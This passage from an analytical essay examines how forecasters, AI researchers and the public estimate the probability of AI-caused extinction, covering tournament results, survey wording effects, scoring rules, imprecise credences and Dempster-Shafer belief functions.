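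The groups also agreed that powerful AI is likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

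The sceptics gave a 30% chance to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included the death of half the population and very low human well-being as well as extinction, so some of the agreement comes from the broader list. But the tournament's participants also agreed more closely when the questions looked further ahead. In a survey afterwards, the superforecasters who replied gave a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 2%, about nine times as high. If human-level AI arrived by 2070, the figures were 1% and 6%. With the same assumption and an extra century for the extinction to happen, they were 3% and 7%, a ratio of just over two.

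### How much to trust a chain of theory

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned participants were more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future, though they said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. This difference affects every estimate in the style of Carlsmith's.

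The groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, so they considered a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what to make of this. One thought the concerned group had no choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain the steps, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another accepted that explanation but still thought that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which hasn't persuaded smart people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too.

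This is a reasonable worry, but the institute recruited these superforecasters because they disagreed strongly with the other side, so their resistance is weaker evidence than the same resistance from superforecasters picked at random. It is also unclear whether distrust of theory makes people more accurate, which the institute lists among the questions it would still like to study.

### What the surveys measured

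Most AI researchers have never entered a forecasting tournament, so surveys are the main source for their views. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. One version of a question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered that version. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

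Another AI Impacts question sounds similar but covers the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence in general. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page on a prediction market, reproduces it. Respondents assume that such intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five categories, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so respondents can also count a permanent dictatorship as "extremely bad". Listing five categories may also lead people to give each one some probability, much as Tversky and Koehler's students gave causes of death more probability when they saw them listed separately.

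*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also shows how much the estimates depend on who answers. It reports answers to an adapted version of the disempowerment question from people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to come, the question was worded slightly differently, and AI had improved for more than two years since the researchers' survey.

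Definitions can raise the numbers just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. A newspaper could truthfully report that experts see a more than 10% chance of catastrophe from most AI risks within five years, but readers would imagine something much worse than a $100 billion loss.

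Other surveys have asked about AI's effects more generally. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast is compatible with almost any probability of extinction. The review also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, and that different question wordings produce substantially different answers.

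*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers on the disempowerment question. The models learned from text that people wrote, including arguments about p(doom), so their agreement with human estimates isn't independent support for those estimates.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

The public's answers are even less stable than the experts'. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports an earlier survey in which the median American gave about a 15% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, though the most common answer was around 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as a comparison group for its tournament, and their median estimate of the same risk was 2%.

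The institute then asked people from the same sample again in a different way. It showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss at 1 in 2, a lifetime risk of death by lightning at 1 in 300,000 and a newborn's chance of becoming US president at 1 in 10 million, then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for AI extinction was now 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than 2%. titotal quotes this result in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

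A ticket that pays £100 if AI causes extinction would have a fair price of £2 under the first answer and about one three-thousandth of a penny under the second, so no one could coherently accept both answers.

titotal, a blogger critical of these estimates, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just seen. The examples probably pulled people towards tiny chances. But percentages may have been pulling them the other way, since people rarely use a percentage for anything less likely than 1%. The follow-up also changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. Below the institute's announcement, one reader suggested a better experiment, which would show some people the lightning and president examples as percentages and show others odds for likelier events, such as the roll of a die.

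An institute employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic who had raised the issue accepted this but noted that a smaller effect could still be large. If the new wording lowered an expert's answer by a factor of only a thousand, 3% would become 0.003%.

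Many members of the public probably have no settled estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They form an answer when asked, using cues in the question, so a politician who quotes 2% or 15% as the public's view is relying heavily on the question's wording. Carlsmith's estimate is less prone to this problem because he spent a long time on it and wrote down his reasons.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

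Nobody can yet check the tournament's forecasts for 2100, but some of its questions were about earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were already known.

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

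| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depend on how fast AI was improving, so they are closer to one observation than to four. On any single question, the experts' probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make them 65 times likelier on the experts' view than on the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence for the experts.

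The experts did worse than the superforecasters where change was slow. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Experts seem to have expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend.

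Forecasters' accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risk. This is the most important result for the argument about extinction.

The superforecasters' surprise about AI should still make them somewhat more concerned, but their own answers limit how much. In the survey after the tournament, assuming that human-level AI was certain by 2070 raised their median estimate of the risk only from 0.225% to 1%. A superforecaster who changes only her view of how soon AI is coming would therefore remain well below the AI experts. To match their estimates, she would also have to change her mind about what such systems would do or whether people could stop them, and a mathematics test provides little evidence about either.

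### Evidence without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor make the more basic objection that forecasters can't rely on past cases, theory or their own track records to estimate the probability of AI extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that choosing past cases to base a forecast on is always partly a matter of judgement. An estimate of car accidents might change by 20% depending on the data chosen, which an insurer can accept. Greece leaving the euro in 2015 would have been unprecedented, but a forecaster could still compare it with other failed negotiations or other countries that had withdrawn from treaties. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of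 it.

titotal shows that even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough. Researchers had collected more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks of that size occur. titotal extended the line to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, a figure he advises against taking seriously. The data cover attacks across about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the line has to continue for another seven. If it curved down only slightly, the answer could be 1,000 times lower.

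Theory does not help test the estimates either. Several forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain performs, and rely on a guess about how much that is. Even if both guesses were right, we could not infer from them whether people would keep control of the AI.

These are good reasons to expect large errors, and titotal adds that a probability has no natural limits to keep an error small. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is between 10,000 and a few billion. A guess at the chance of extinction could be wrong by a much larger factor. But we can't infer the direction of the error from a lack of evidence, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a further argument for their suggestion that the estimates are too high.

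### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Part of that argument concerns the logarithmic scoring rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. Suppose Maya gives a disaster a 1% chance and Tom gives it one in a million. If it happens, Maya scores −4.6 and Tom −13.8. If it doesn't, Maya scores −0.01 and Tom almost exactly 0. So even if Tom is right, Maya loses only a hundredth of a point each time, and she could hide that loss by doing slightly better than him on everyday questions.

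Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports exactly what she knows. The other does the same but never reports less than 1%. They forecast different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. With the Brier score, which measures squared error, it would take about a trillion.

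The number is so large because the gap between the forecasters is tiny compared with the effect of luck. The second forecaster goes wrong on only one question in a hundred and loses an average of 0.0025 points on those, or 0.000025 points per question overall. Luck makes each forecaster's score vary by about 0.5 points from one question to the next, which is 20,000 times the gap. The effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes 20,000 squared, or 400 million, forecasts just to reduce that effect to the size of the gap, and 100 million is, if anything, too low.

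But this result assumes the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%. Roughly 100,000 forecasts are then enough.

Another, much easier test uses 2,000 questions on which the second forecaster said 1%. If he were calibrated, about 20 of the events would happen. In this example only about 10 will, and a shortfall that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimate "empirically undetectable", because a few thousand questions about rare events would be enough to detect it.

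But a forecaster who passed that test on floods and bank failures might still forecast AI badly. This is the main problem with track records: skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and no scoring rule can fix that. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, which nobody would believe.

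They also argue that the logarithmic rule encourages high estimates. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores infinitely badly, so they think an uncertain forecaster should report the top of her range. This isn't quite right, because a forecaster evenly split between 0.01% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the arithmetic mean, 0.505%. In ratio terms that is much closer to the higher figure, but it is also her correct credence, for the reasons given against Bates's 1.6%.

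People sometimes overestimate rare events for a worse reason. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high. Some of the 1% and 5% answers about AI may come from the same habit, but it can't explain the estimates of people who worked through the arguments and arrived at 20%.

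### Scoring people against one another

A few months before the tournament began, its organisers wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extinction risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. For questions beyond 2030 the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and participants scored higher the closer their predictions were to the others' forecasts.

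The idea is that if everyone works hard and has no better way to predict the others' answers, the best strategy is to find the right answer and expect the others to find it too. In some trials, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies, forecasts under this rule were as good as those under ordinary scoring.

The participants with the highest reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100. Hadshar reports a median of 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

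These results favour the sceptics if a high score means good judgement, but the score may measure something else. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small community who talk to one another a lot. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical view will predict the group well without trying, and someone with an unusual view will score badly even if the view is correct. Since most participants gave low probabilities, this alone could give people with low estimates higher scores.

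Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method works only if effort brings people closer to the truth, which they doubt for AI. They also point out that future participants can look up the published medians. In a repeat of the tournament, someone who wanted a high score could predict that the superforecasters' median would be near 0.38% without thinking about AI.

### What forecasters can still learn

Defenders of these forecasts reply that widely scattered numbers are a reason to ask what people disagree about. Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. We ask both how likely an AI-assisted cyberattack is to shut down the US power grid for a day. The first says 1% and would raise her extinction estimate tenfold if it happened. The second says 80% and would raise his extinction estimate only to 10.2%. Within a few years they will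 know whose view of AI was more accurate on that point.

The defenders also see value in watching an estimate change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022. Some commentators were still saying then that Russia wouldn't invade, which it did on 24 February.

This is a good answer to the view that unusual events can't be forecast. It is less useful for judging the final probability of AI catastrophe, because the Metaculus forecasters found out within weeks whether they were right. AI forecasters can get that kind of feedback only on the intermediate questions, and the first 38 results from the tournament didn't favour either side on long-term risk. More of its questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that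 artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

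## Is a single number enough?

Two people can both give something a 10% chance even though one knows far more about it. Suppose one engineer has watched a machine run ten times and seen it fail once, while another has watched 1,000 runs and seen 100 failures. If they go by the proportion of failures, both put the chance that the next run will fail at 10%. If it does fail, the first engineer has seen two failures in 11 runs and moves to 18%, while the second has seen 101 in 1,001 and moves to 10.1%.

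The economist John Maynard Keynes described this difference in 1921, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, he wrote, but either way "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this the weight of an argument.

We have no record of other civilisations building advanced AI, so a forecaster can't show the weight of her evidence by counting cases. She can still report her credence's resilience, which is how little she expects it to change as she learns more. Lewis (2020) recommends this in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. In his example, a person's best guess is 0.37, but she expects an hour's thought to move it up or down by a factor of 2. He would rather she state both than say "roughly 0.4", which leaves out part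 of what she thinks.

For her current credence of 0.37 to match her expected future credence, she also has to think that her number is twice as likely to halve as to double. An even chance of 0.74 or 0.185 would average 0.46.

Resilience matters when there is time to learn more before deciding, though it doesn't change what a bet is worth today. Suppose a £12 million safeguard would prevent a £100 million loss if the machine fails. At a 10% chance of failure, neither engineer should buy it. If they can watch one more run before deciding, the engineer who has seen 1,000 runs gains nothing, because no single result could raise her estimate above 12%. The other engineer has a 10% chance of seeing his estimate rise to 18%, where the safeguard is worth about £6 million more than it costs, so watching the run is worth about £600,000 to him.

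A resilient credence doesn't always have much evidence behind it. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) asks whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. You have almost no evidence, but you should clearly be close to 50%, and it is hard to imagine learning anything that would change that. A dogmatist's credence is also resilient. Carlsmith's 5%, however, varied with his mood, without any new evidence. A forecaster should therefore say what she expects to move her number, because staying steady through an afternoon's thought is very different from staying steady through five years of AI development.

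### Ranges in place of numbers

Some philosophers think that people often shouldn't have a single number. Elga describes a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why you should think the next object is 54% likely to be toothpaste, rather than 18% or 91%. On this view, even a perfect reasoner with your evidence should have an imprecise credence, a range such as 10–80%.

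James Joyce, one of the main defenders of imprecise credences, argues that a person with ambiguous or incomplete evidence should keep every credence that the evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a committee in your head. Each member has precise credences and revises them by Bayes' rule, and the committee as a whole represents what you believe. If you have seen a coin land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, every member puts the chance of heads at about 50%, but if you know nothing about the coin, their answers range from 0 to 100%.

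Someone who can't rule out either end of Carlsmith's range could use a committee whose estimates run from 1% to 40%. She would have no opinion on whether an AI catastrophe is more likely than rolling a six, but she would think it less likely than a coin landing heads. She would also support a free measure that cut every member's estimate by a tenth, because all the members would favor it.

A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg gives another reason to take ranges seriously. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. But the choices make sense if the probability of red is one third, the probability of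 blue is anywhere from zero to two thirds, and people dislike betting at unknown odds.

Defenders of precise credences can reply that resilience already distinguishes the coin you have watched from the coin you know nothing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this, but points out that resilience alone doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin. It isn't obvious that this preference is justified at all. Some experiments have found Ellsberg's pattern less often than psychologists expected, and people who show it may suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

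A range also doesn't measure the weight of evidence. If one witness tells you that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness tells you that it favours tails, you have more evidence than you had before hearing them, but your range may be just as wide.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have an imprecise credence, because there is no good account of how she should act on it. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is 10–80%. Someone tells you about two bets, then offers them to you one right after the other.

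| | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | You lose $10 | You win $15 |
| Bet B | You win $15 | You lose $10 |

If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather, so refusing both would be a mistake. A person with a precise credence never makes this mistake. Bet A is worth taking if her credence is below 60%, Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, and every number meets at least one condition. But your committee is split on each bet. If you may refuse a bet whenever the committee is split, you may refuse Bet A, then Bet B, and give up a certain $5.

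Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. You could bet according to the midpoint of your range, 45%, but then you would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which is the precision you were trying to avoid. You could let your choices narrow your range, so that refusing Bet A leaves you at 60–80%, but then putting on a rain poncho would have to make you more confident of rain. Or you could plan to accept Bet B if you refuse Bet A. Elga replies that if you care only about money, Bet B has the same consequences whether or not you were offered Bet A first, so refusing Bet A can't make it irrational to refuse Bet B.

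Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument fails against one rule. The rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value, across all committee members, is highest. Someone who follows it can see that if she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B and be sure of the $5, but if she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B too and get nothing. She therefore accepts both bets.

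Elga adds that this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose you can bet on a fair coin that someone has already tossed, winning $15 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The bet is worth $2.50. Before you decide, a friend who has seen the coin and knows tomorrow's weather offers to tell you whether they "match", meaning heads and rain or tails and no rain. If they match, heads is as likely as rain, so your credence in heads becomes 10–80%. If they don't match, it becomes 20–90%. In both cases the most pessimistic member of your committee expects a loss, so you would refuse a bet that you currently want. Under this rule, you should therefore pay up to $2.50 not to be told.

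Other philosophers reject Elga's standards. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), even treats our intuitions about choices made over time as evidence for imprecise credences.

Elga's argument is about perfect rationality, so an ordinary forecaster can still admit that she can't narrow her estimate further than 1–40%. But anyone who wants to act on that range needs a decision rule. Suppose a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 5%. A government that plans for the highest estimate will take it, while one that acts only when every estimate in the range supports the precaution won't.

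Ranges are also harder to score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects her best score only if she reports what she believes. The logarithmic rule has this property for single probabilities, but *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities such as ranges. Forecasters who gave ranges would therefore find it even harder to build a track record than those who give single numbers.

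### When a range gives no answer

Imprecision causes the most trouble for people who want to judge an action by all its consequences, however distant. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, compares giving to a malaria charity with giving to one that grants wishes to sick children. The malaria charity clearly does more good in the short run, but the unknown later consequences of each gift probably matter more than the ones we can assess. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, calls this kind of problem complex cluelessness and separates it from simple cases, where we can more easily treat unknown good and bad effects as equally likely.

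Lewis treats complex cluelessness as a problem of fragile (low-resilience) credences, so a person can still have a best guess and act on it. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, thinks a best guess would be arbitrary. He argues that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give the first a higher expected value. But we understand those consequences only coarsely, and we haven't thought of some of them. He would therefore represent each action's expected value as a range, and prefer an action only if it was better under every plausible way of filling in the details.

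Suppose a safety project has a 0.5% to 1% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe and a 0.2% to 0.8% chance of causing one by making companies overconfident. Its net effect could range from a 0.8-point reduction in risk to a 0.3-point increase. DiGiovanni's rule does not settle whether the project is worth doing, even though most of that range is a reduction in risk. He concludes that we have no impartial reason, based on total consequences, to prefer any action to any other.

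Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that everyday decisions also have consequences we can't model, and we aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that we understand the mechanisms much better in everyday cases, so our comparisons don't depend on arbitrary choices about the missing details. He also rejects the idea that unknown effects cancel out, because learning about a single new effect would upset the balance. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo, 2026) endorses Elga's case for precise credences and so doesn't accept that we are clueless in this way.

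Ranges lead to this conclusion only with a rule that requires unanimity. Given the same figures, someone using the worst-case rule would reject the safety project, and someone using the midpoints would approve it. DiGiovanni also limits his conclusion to people trying to do the most good across the whole cosmos. He thinks other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide them. A government that mainly wants its citizens to survive the next fifty years has far fewer consequences to weigh, so his argument gives it little reason to ignore AI.

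### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Organisations that advise governments use a simpler solution. They give a probability and separately describe how well supported it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales. On its likelihood scale, "very likely" means at least 90%, "unlikely" means at most 33% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high, and IPCC authors choose a level based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. They generally use the likelihood scale only for findings in which they have high confidence. If they applied the same standard to human extinction from AI, they would probably report low confidence and give no probability.

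American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose likelihood scale begins with "almost no chance" for 1–5%, "very unlikely" for 5–20% and "unlikely" for 20–45%. Carlsmith's 5% falls on the boundary between the first two terms, and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is below the scale's 1% minimum. To avoid confusion, the directive also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

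Confidence in an estimate can mean several things. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study decisions under uncertainty, argued in 2018 that analysts should report three aspects of it separately: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information is likely to change the estimate. In an experiment, they found that each aspect had its own effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions.

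Confidence in Carlsmith's 5% should be low because much of the evidence was conceptual, his reviewers disagreed enormously, and his own number was unstable. But an official who reads only "low confidence" can't tell which of these problems it refers to, and they call for different responses. If the evidence is poor, she might pay for research. If she expects important information next year, she might postpone whatever can wait.

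### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a more mathematical solution. Lohn thinks probability describes randomness well, such as which face of a die will come up, but describes ignorance poorly, such as not knowing what is on the faces. He argues that most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance.

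He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one and at most four of the six faces have a star. If you assume that the unseen faces are like the seen ones, the probability of rolling a star is one in three.

Lohn describes this state of knowledge with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die they are (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). He calls C the Belief in the event. Its Plausibility is 1 − N, which is 4/6 here. These terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In simple cases, Belief and Plausibility are the lower and upper ends of an imprecise credence, so a range of 10–80% for rain corresponds to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

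The theory is meant for indirect evidence. Suppose Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That justifies a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt, but the other 0.2 is ignorance rather than evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Lohn can adjust an AI expert's estimate in the same way. If he thinks the expert is only 30% reliable, he can multiply the first two numbers by 0.3 and assign the rest to ignorance, so (0.2, 0.8, 0) becomes (0.06, 0.24, 0.7).

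Lohn mainly objects to p(doom) because the same number can describe very different states of knowledge. He gets a probability from the three numbers by leaving out ignorance and calculating p = C/(C + N). An expert who gives catastrophe a 25% probability might therefore have strong evidence against it, with values of (0.25, 0.75, 0) and a Plausibility of only 25%. Or she might know almost nothing, with values of (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) and a Plausibility of 99.7%.

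People with the same Belief can also give different probabilities. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave AI catastrophe about 0.1%, and the concerned group gave it 25%. Lohn shows that (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) produces 0.1%, while (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) produces 25%. If the groups held those views, they would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree only on the case against it and how much they didn't know.

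Lohn doesn't claim that those were the groups' real views, since nobody asked them for the three numbers. Their Beliefs do seem to have differed, because the precedents cited by the concerned participants were evidence for catastrophe and those cited by the sceptics were evidence against it.

### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 15% and another puts it at 20%. Lohn first has to decide how to interpret the remaining 85% and 80%. If he treats them as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts' triplets are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0). He then multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. This gives a weight of 0.03 (0.15 × 0.2) to agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 (0.85 × 0.8) to agreement on safety, and the remaining 0.29 to conflict.

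Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 3% and Plausibility rises to 32%. The table shows how much the answer depends on what the experts meant.

| Meaning of the other 85% and 80% | Dempster's rule: Belief / Plausibility | Yager's rule: Belief / Plausibility |
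|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% / 100% | 32% / 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2% / 4.2% | 3% / 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.8% / 58% | 7.6% / 59% |

Under Dempster's rule, the same two estimates produce a Belief of either 4.2% or 32%, depending on information the experts did not give. Lohn would answer that we should therefore ask them for it.

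Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a kind of geometric averaging instead, which gives the pair in the last row a Belief of 5.2%.

But even when the evidence is independent, Dempster's rule can give a badly wrong answer. In the earlier example, two people started at 1 in 1,000 and each reached about 1% on separate evidence, so the correct combined figure was about 9%. If we write each person's view as (0.01, 0.99, 0), Dempster's rule gives about 0.01%, roughly 900 times too low. The rule treats each 1% as strong evidence against catastrophe, as if both people had started at 50%, but each had found evidence for it.

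The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example of how strangely Dempster's rule can handle conflict. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so once Dempster's rule discards the conflict, it treats a tumour as certain. Yager's rule assigns almost all the weight to ignorance, which seems much more sensible here.

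### Turning ignorance into a probability

A more basic problem with Lohn's formula for probability, C/(C + N), is that a single weak argument for catastrophe produces a p(doom) of 100% if the expert knows of no argument against it. An expert whose triplet is (0.2, 0, 0.8) has some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance, but the formula gives her a probability of 0.2 ÷ 0.2, or 100%.

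An obvious alternative is to split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, so that p = C + I/2.

| Triplet (C, N, I) | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability with ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| The die: (1/6, 2/6, 3/6) | 33% | 42% |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 100% | 60% |
| (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) | 25% | 50% |
| Possible sceptic: (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) | 0.1% | 25% |
| Possible concerned participant: (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) | 25% | 50% |

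Lohn uses the last two rows to show that the same Belief can underlie probabilities that differ by a factor of 250. If we split the ignorance evenly, the probabilities differ only by a factor of two, so the disagreement he describes is partly a product of his formula.

Splitting the ignorance evenly isn't right either, because it gives any event we know nothing about a 50% chance. A better method is to ask what probability the expert would give if she set her evidence aside, and apply that to the share assigned to ignorance. If she would say 1%, then (0.2, 0, 0.8) becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 1%, or 20.8%, and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) becomes about 1.1%. The formula by Ord and colleagues for doubts about an argument works the same way. The expert therefore has to supply this fourth number before the other three can be turned into a probability.

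Plausibility needs similar care. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policies. But in the case of (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.7% and no catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.9%. An expert who knew nothing at all would give 100% to both. A politician who heard only the 99.7% would probably mistake it for a prediction.

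Lohn acknowledges several of these limitations. He says that no method of combining evidence is always best and that the methods can give "strange and varied outcomes", which he considers an important shortcoming. Belief and Plausibility still try to put numbers on something nobody can measure, so he wants policymakers to be as sceptical of them as they are of probabilities. They may even be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. But he thinks they could be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of what she says. His main aim is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, and he accepts that probability may turn out to be the best tool.

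Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on any of the formulas. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts can answer both of these added questions in words. An expert who says 10% because she has found good arguments on both sides will answer them very differently from one who says 10% because she has hardly looked.

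## When does a modest probability of catastrophe justify action?

A precaution is worth taking if it passes a break-even test:

reduction in probability × loss averted > cost

The cost includes any benefits people give up as well as the money they spend.

Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's 5% estimate, and a US government programme would remove a fiftieth of the risk. The probability falls from 5% to 4.9%, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, the programme saves 330,000 lives in expectation.

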